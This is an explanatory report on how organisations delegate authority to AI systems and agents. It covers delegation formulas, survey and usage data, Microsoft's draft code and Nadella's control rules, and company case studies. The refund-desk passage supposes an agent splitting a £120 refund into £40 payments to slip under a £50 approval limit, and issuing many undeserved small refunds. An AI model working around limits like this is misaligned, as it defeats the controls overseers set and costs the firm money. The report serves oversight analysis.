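An AI's reliability can change after a firm has decided how much authority to give it. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes a policy that adjusts this authority continuously. The firm combines the AI's recommendation with one from an existing method that it has already tested:

final decision = α × AI's recommendation + (1 − α) × existing method's recommendation

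α sets the AI's share of authority, from 0 for none to 1 for all. Suppose an AI recommends putting 80 per cent of a fund into shares and the existing method recommends 40 per cent. With α at 0.25, the fund puts in 50 per cent. This works well for quantities but not for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to sign a contract, because they can't be split. The retailer could, however, buy a quarter of its boxes from the supplier that the AI recommends.

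The policy uses Bayes' rule to update the firm's beliefs about the conditions it faces, then lowers α when acting on those beliefs looks dangerous. Dixon measures the danger as

uncertainty × (1 + sudden change in beliefs) × expected loss

For example, suppose a firm thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a crisis that would cost it £100,000, and its beliefs have been steady. Uncertainty, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.47 and the expected loss is £10,000, so the measure is about 4,700. The next day, bad news raises the chance to 50 per cent. Uncertainty is now 1, the change in beliefs is 0.51 and the expected loss is £50,000, so the measure rises to about 75,500, sixteen times as much. Oddly, if the firm became certain of a crisis, uncertainty would be 0 and so would the measure. Dixon allows for other formulas, and a firm would probably want to use one of those instead.

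Dixon's policy raises α based on the AI's past accuracy, not just because the AI reports more confidence. This helps with the calibration problem, but the firm needs cases whose outcomes it knows.

Dixon tested the policy in simulated financial markets, with 500 runs for each quality of AI. The table shows average growth per year.

| Quality of the AI | Existing method alone | AI alone | Dixon's policy |
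|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 2.0% | −0.4% | 1.3% |
| Unstable, then fails | 5.3% | −2.5% | 5.6% |
| Improving | 4.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Perfect | 4.7% | 8.9% | 6.1% |

The policy is a kind of insurance. With the unstable AI, it reduced the largest fall in the portfolio's value from 35 to 12.5 per cent. But with the best AI, it lowered annual growth by 2.8 percentage points, so £100 would grow to about £181 over ten years instead of £235.

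Dixon also compared the policy with five simpler ones, including a fixed α and a rule that trusts the AI whenever it reports high confidence. The policy ranked first in three of the four scenarios for AI quality. When the AI was consistently poor, a simpler rule that pulls decisions back towards the existing method did slightly better. These rankings use a score that penalises giving authority to AI in risky conditions, and Dixon designed the policy to do well on that score. The policy's average rank on investment return relative to risk was no better than the confidence rule's. Dixon replayed the policy on past market data, but none of the tests involved a firm using it for live decisions.

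*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) tested a way of scoring how independently an AI agent performs each task. It distinguishes independence from authority. An agent that may order up to 500 kettles but asks a person every time has authority without much independence. The test used the beer distribution game, a simulation in which each business in a supply chain orders stock from the next. Greater independence was only weakly linked to costs. It helped businesses near the factory and harmed those near the customer, so a level of independence that suits one part of a supply chain may not suit another.

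The other frameworks have less evidence. Csaszar and colleagues, Konsynski and colleagues, and Holmström offer arguments and examples but do not test whether firms that follow their advice make better decisions. *Reinterpreting agency theory in the era of artificial intelligence* (2026) proposes judging delegation by whether an AI stayed within the limits its users believe they set, but researchers have yet to validate this measure. The review rule is arithmetic and needs no such test, although a firm still has to measure how much its reviewers reduce mistakes.

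### Rules that companies have written

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for its own AI models. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Models must accept being shut down, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

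Suppose an agent at the refund desk may pay up to £50 without approval and a customer is owed £120. The agent could send three refunds of £40, but under Microsoft's draft it would have to leave the refund unpaid. The review rule, by contrast, allows less human control whenever the saving is large enough. A strict ranking will sometimes waste time or money, but it doesn't depend on the agent correctly estimating when an exception is worthwhile.

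Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, points out that the code applies only to Microsoft's in-house models. Many firms use models from several developers, and training may not make any of them obey perfectly. A month after the draft appeared, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (2026), proposed rules for this situation in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*. He argues that companies should treat an AI model like a powerful employee who could make mistakes or be compromised, even without bad intent, and should "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it".

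In practice, this means giving each model an identity, limiting what it can reach, recording what it does and placing the controls outside the model. The retailer's payment system would then reject any refund above £50 that lacked a clerk's approval, whatever the agent had concluded. Nadella accepts that models can help check each other, but warns against relying on this, because a company could end up with one system it doesn't understand watching another. Constantin (2026) reports in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* that Nadella's seven rules also include a way for an authorised person to stop a model mid-task.

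Outside controls are easier to test than a model's character. An engineer can submit a £60 refund, which is over the limit, and see whether the payment system blocks it. But a limit on each refund doesn't stop an undeserved £40 refund, and an agent could issue thousands of those without breaking it. The retailer would also need the kind of automatic stop on the total that Knight Capital lacked.

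## What organisations have handed over so far

Companies let software commit their money long before anyone wrote a code of conduct for AI agents. A bank has only a second or two to accept or decline a card payment, too little time for a person to approve each one, so software decides and staff handle complaints afterwards. Online shops use software to change prices and reorder stock in much the same way, and in 2012 Knight Capital's program was sending orders to stock exchanges by itself. In all of these cases, the software acts first and people audit its decisions later, if at all.

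*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports a survey of 118 firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. The firms said that 55 per cent of their uses of AI involved some automated decision-making, but that only 2 per cent were fully autonomous. They rated 62 per cent of uses as having a low impact on the business and 16 per cent as having a high impact.

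The 2 per cent figure is a share of AI uses, and the share of decisions could be very different. Suppose a bank has 50 uses of AI. One screens a million card payments a day without human approval, and the other 49 each handle 10,000 cases a day with some human involvement. The card screening is the only fully autonomous use, so it makes up 2 per cent of the bank's uses, but it handles about two-thirds of the cases. The survey also predates most AI agents. The regulators' 2026 survey covers them, and the law firm Burges Salmon (2026) expects the results by the end of the year.

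### How Amazon automated its buying

Amazon moved authority over its retail buying to software in stages. TheWrap's *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*, an extract from Alex Kantrowitz's book *Always Day One*, describes the change through interviews with former employees. Vendor managers used to decide how much of a product, such as Tide detergent, to stock in each warehouse, when it should arrive and what Amazon would pay. They then negotiated with the manufacturer and placed the order.

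In 2012 senior executives at Amazon began to ask whether algorithms could do this better. Ralf Herbrich, who joined that November as director of machine learning, found that textbook methods worked for perhaps 1,000 products. Amazon had 20 million, and the methods failed on those that sold only occasionally. Herbrich's team tested each new formula by replaying the previous year's orders and comparing the outcome with the staff's results.

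A replay like this can reveal that staff bought too much, but it is less informative when they bought too little. If a warehouse held 100 coats and sold all of them, the records don't show whether customers would have bought 110 or 300.

Once the forecasts were good enough, Amazon added them to the vendor managers' ordering tools, but the managers still made the decisions. In 2015 Amazon named the programme Hands off the Wheel. Executives set high targets for the share of retail actions that software should complete without human involvement. They discouraged staff from stepping in, and in some cases a vendor manager needed approval from the senior manager of the product category to overrule the software.

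The programme eventually spread across the retail business. People familiar with it told the Los Angeles Times (2018) that algorithms had taken over forecasting, ordering and price negotiation, and TheWrap describes suppliers negotiating with a computer portal instead of a vendor manager. Amazon says the aim is to free staff to build new products, not to cut jobs, and many vendor managers did move to other roles in the company. One former employee recalled asking in a meeting whether staff were working themselves out of a job, and the presenter eventually agreed that the programme would reduce human involvement.

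The story relies on former employees' memories and Amazon's description of its own aims, so it is better evidence of who made the decisions than of whether the decisions improved.

Targets like Amazon's can also reward the wrong thing. In *Should AI agents be making financial decisions?* (Mills, 2026), Maik Taro Wehmeyer, whose company Taktile sells decision software to banks and insurers, warns that a firm can automate more decisions while its results get worse. Banks and insurers often automate simple cases first and add more as the software proves accurate, but the later cases tend to be harder. Suppose an insurer lets software settle 800 of its 1,000 daily claims instead of 600. If the software gets 10 per cent of the extra 200 wrong and clerks got 2 per cent wrong, the insurer makes 16 more mistakes a day. At £500 each, those mistakes cost £8,000 a day, while the insurer saves perhaps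 £2,400 of clerks' time.

### How long AI agents work alone

The most detailed figures on AI agents come from the companies that sell them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses Claude Code, the company's agent for writing software. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch to automatic approval. New users ran it with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent.

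Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving every action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. Among the five arrangements, this is a move from software that acts after approval to software that acts unless a person stops it.

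Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may simply give the agent harder work. Many interruptions also have little to do with oversight. Users supplied missing information or corrections in 32 per cent of interruptions, while in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they supply information or corrections in only about 3 per cent of turns.

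The median turn in this work lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% lasted over 45 minutes in January 2026, up from under 25 minutes about three months earlier. The increase was gradual, with no jump when a new model came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that its models could already work alone for longer than people let them.

Anthropic also examined 998,481 single actions by agents that its customers had built for many purposes. It had Claude classify each one:

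| Feature of the action | Share of actions |
|---|---|
| The agent had some safeguard, such as limited permissions or required approval | 80% |
| A person seemed to be involved in some way | 73% |
| The action seemed irreversible, such as emailing a customer | 0.8% |

The figures for human involvement are probably too high, because Claude sometimes reported a person's involvement where there was none, but customers may also review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it. People were involved less often in complex tasks (67 per cent of actions) than in the simplest ones (87 per cent), perhaps because approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. The 0.8 per cent of actions that were irreversible amount to about 8,000 in this sample alone.

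OpenAI's data suggest that most people use agents lightly and a few use them heavily. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other office work. In the four weeks to mid-June 2026, 17.3 per cent of people with business accounts used Codex, but it produced 63.3 per cent of the text and code that business users got from OpenAI's two main products. More than a tenth of all Codex users ran at least three agents at once at some point each week.

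OpenAI's staff use agents far more. On 11 June the median employee had agents running for 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile had recently reached about 71 hours a day, counting each parallel agent separately. Someone who works an eight-hour day has less than seven minutes to supervise each agent-hour, so they can't follow everything the agents do.

Johnston and colleagues, all OpenAI employees or paid contractors, say the company is atypical because its staff know the models well and can use them without limits. Running time is also an imperfect measure of how much authority an agent has, since the agent might spend three hours on a report that a person then reads line by line.

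### Agents under the five arrangements

Evidence from outside the AI developers suggests that companies keep most agents under close control. Between July and October 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed people who build agents (*Measuring Agents in Production*, 2025). Of 306 responses, 86 described systems in use or on trial. Among the 60 respondents who answered a question about autonomy, 68 per cent let the agent take at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47 per cent allowed fewer than five.

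Pan and colleagues also interviewed 20 teams about their agents. Sixteen had laid out the sequence of work in advance. One agent, which prepares requests for medical insurers' approval, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is necessary, then identifies risks. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and that agent worked in an isolated test environment with strict automatic checks.

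Steps are a crude measure of authority, because an agent can take ten steps to read some files or one to send a payment. Most respondents also came through conferences and professional networks, and they were using 2025 models. Still, the interviews and usage data together include examples of all five arrangements:

| Arrangement | Example |
|---|---|
| Software provides information | An agent writes bug reports for engineers but can't change the live system |
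| Software recommends | An agent suggests how to fix a fault, and engineers carry out the fix |
| Software acts after approval | Claude Code on its default settings |
| Software acts unless a person stops it | Claude Code with automatic approval, while the user watches |
| Software acts and people audit later | An insurer pays routine claims automatically and later checks for recurring errors |

The same product can appear in two rows. A firm that reports "using Claude Code" has therefore revealed little about who decides.

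### What business surveys ask

Official surveys have much larger samples but fewer questions about authority. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses about 117,000 responses to a US Census Bureau survey, mostly from the winter of 2025–26. About 18 per cent of firms used AI. Of these, 66 per cent used it only to help people with their tasks, and most of the firms that had replaced tasks with AI had replaced only a few. The paper also reports that AI had reduced employment at only 2 per cent of firms.

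A firm can hand over many decisions without replacing a task entirely or cutting a job. If software settles 95 per cent of refund claims and clerks handle the difficult ones, the manager might well tell a survey that AI helps the clerks. Only about 10 per cent of the firms the Census Bureau approached responded, and those that did may differ from the rest.

For *AI Adoption Research*, a survey by the UK government's technology department (DSIT), interviewers phoned 3,500 firms with at least five employees between February and May 2025. They asked the 16 per cent that used AI how much human oversight they applied to its "outputs or decisions". Of these firms, 84 per cent reported at least some human input or checking, 67 per cent reported a significant amount, and 2 per cent reported none.

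This question puts a marketing email and a refused loan in the same category. It also doesn't distinguish approval, in which people check a decision before it takes effect, from algorithmic execution, in which they might audit it a week later. Most of these firms used AI to produce text. Only 7 per cent of them, or about 1 per cent of all firms, used agents. British firms have adopted AI quickly since then, and by June 2026 about 35 per cent of those with ten or more employees used it, according to the Office for National Statistics.

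Financial firms report using agents much more. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) found that 52 per cent of financial firms were adopting agents, although more than half of those were still running trials. The sample included 203 financial technology companies and 149 traditional institutions, so it leans towards firms that adopt technology early. Four of the five most common uses of AI were internal, such as process automation and software engineering. Asked about the main risks of AI, 55 per cent of the firms named the loss of human oversight.

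Surveys by consultancies and software vendors are weaker evidence. *When the machine should stop and call a human* (Bolling, 2026) cites a Deloitte report in which nearly three-quarters of companies planned to deploy agents within two years, but only one in five had mature governance for them. Deloitte sells advice on deploying and governing agents, and firms interested in that advice may be more likely to answer its surveys. The deployment figure also doesn't cover what the agents will be allowed to decide.

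Pollicino (2026), in *How AI is reorganizing power within our organizations*, argues that AI changes who decides without anyone announcing it. This is plausible and fits the distinction between formal and real authority. However, the consultancy surveys Pollicino cites mostly measure adoption, financial benefits and governance, not who makes decisions. In a more relevant finding, from a 2025 report by the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG, more than half of workers said they used AI without telling their employer. DSIT's interviewers spoke to the person in charge of technology, who can't report whether anyone checks AI if they don't know it is being used.

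### When companies take authority back

Companies probably publicise new AI systems more readily than decisions to abandon them, so the known cases of abandonment may not be typical. In 2018 the American property website Zillow began buying houses, which it aimed to resell within months, and used algorithms' price forecasts to set its offers. In November 2021 it announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its staff. It had written down the value of its houses by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said that house prices had proved much harder to forecast than the company had expected.

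Zillow's forecasts failed, and the process around them made the loss worse. The company could buy thousands of houses before it learned what the earlier ones would sell for, so an error in the forecasts could affect many purchases. A retailer that orders too many coats finds out sooner and loses less on each one. Zillow's employees also took part in the purchases, so the algorithm didn't decide alone.

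At Klarna, a Swedish payments company, the main problem seems to have been the objective. In February 2024 Klarna announced that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of customer-service chats in its first month, which it described as the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna kept the assistant in a narrower role and began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human.

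Both explanations come from the executives responsible, who may prefer to blame an unpredictable market or too much cost-cutting. Outsiders would need each company's records of individual decisions to know how often its software was wrong.

Amazon also had a failure but left the decision with the software. Its forecasts for white socks were badly wrong, which baffled Herbrich because demand for them should be easy to predict. According to TheWrap, a review found that Amazon's data contained 58,000 colour categories and that misspelled colours had disrupted the forecasts. The forecasts recovered once Amazon standardised the colours. Amazon could fix its data and continue, but Zillow would have had to keep risking money on houses while it looked for a better way to forecast their prices.

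Companies may also limit an agent's authority before launch. Pan and colleagues found that research prototypes ran for many more steps without human intervention than agents in use. A new model release can break an agent that worked well before, so some teams keep the old model running alongside the new one.

### What makes a hand-over more likely

Companies seem most willing to hand over decisions that are frequent, easy to check and easy to undo. Software engineering meets all three conditions, and it accounts for nearly half of the agent actions in Anthropic's data. Engineers can run tests to see whether new code works and restore the old version if it doesn't. By contrast, a team whose agent prepares requests to medical insurers may not learn of a mistake until the team loses money or a patient's approval is late.

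This pattern fits the delegation ladder of Csaszar and colleagues, in which authority depends on whether a firm can score decisions and limit the damage from bad ones. It fits less well with Konsynski and colleagues' advice to reserve abduction, or inferring the likely explanation, for people. Working out why a program crashes is abduction, and companies now give that job to agents because they can test whether the resulting fix works.

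Pressure to cut costs also matters. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 80 per cent of builders of deployed agents wanted to raise productivity and 72 per cent to save hours of human work, but only 12 per cent to reduce risk. Time savings are easy to measure, which may be part of their appeal.

Regulation doesn't seem to keep AI out of an industry. In 2024, 75 per cent of the financial firms in the British regulators' survey used AI, compared with 16 per cent of firms across the economy in DSIT's survey a few months later. Regulation may still limit how much AI can decide, which would help explain why so few uses of AI in finance are fully autonomous. But when Pan and colleagues asked builders for their top priority, 38 per cent chose technical performance, including reliability, and only 17 per cent chose compliance. Most of these answers came from engineers, and a bank's lawyers might have answered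 differently.

There is less evidence about staff resistance. Amazon's vendor managers disliked losing their freedom to order, but executives set the targets and controlled the exceptions, so the managers had little power to stop the change. Workers with more bargaining power might have slowed it.

These influences are hard to separate because they often occur together. Software engineers, for example, make frequent, testable and reversible changes, but they also build the agents and understand them better than most people do. Comparing similar decisions in firms that face different rules or costs would be more informative than listing where agents are common.

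Some teams already divide human attention roughly as the review rule suggests. In two of Pan and colleagues' case studies, a second AI model scores the agent's confidence, and experts review the low-scoring answers and a random sample of the high-scoring ones. But 15 of the 20 teams had no set of test cases with known answers, which would make it hard to estimate how many mistakes a review prevents. In the Cambridge survey, 55 per cent of financial firms, and 76 per cent of the large ones, found it difficult to measure the value of their AI. Many firms are therefore expanding their use of AI without the measurements the published frameworks require.

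### Were the approvals real decisions?

A figure for human involvement can include both a manager who investigates a case for ten minutes and one who clicks "approve" without reading it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 per cent of Claude Code's requests for approval, and warns that people stop paying close attention as the requests pile up. Like any low override rate, this high acceptance rate could mean that the agent is nearly always right or that users have stopped checking.

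The usage data and surveys can't show which is closer to the truth, because they don't compare what people approved with what they should have approved. Wehmeyer suggests tracking how often people correct an agent, but that figure is ambiguous in the same way.

Counting approvals can make the less careful of two users appear to exercise more oversight. For example, one engineer might approve each of an agent's 100 actions within a second, while another turns on automatic approval but watches the work and stops the agent when it starts to delete the wrong files. Approval records would show 100 human decisions by the first engineer and none by the second, although only the second checked the agent's work.
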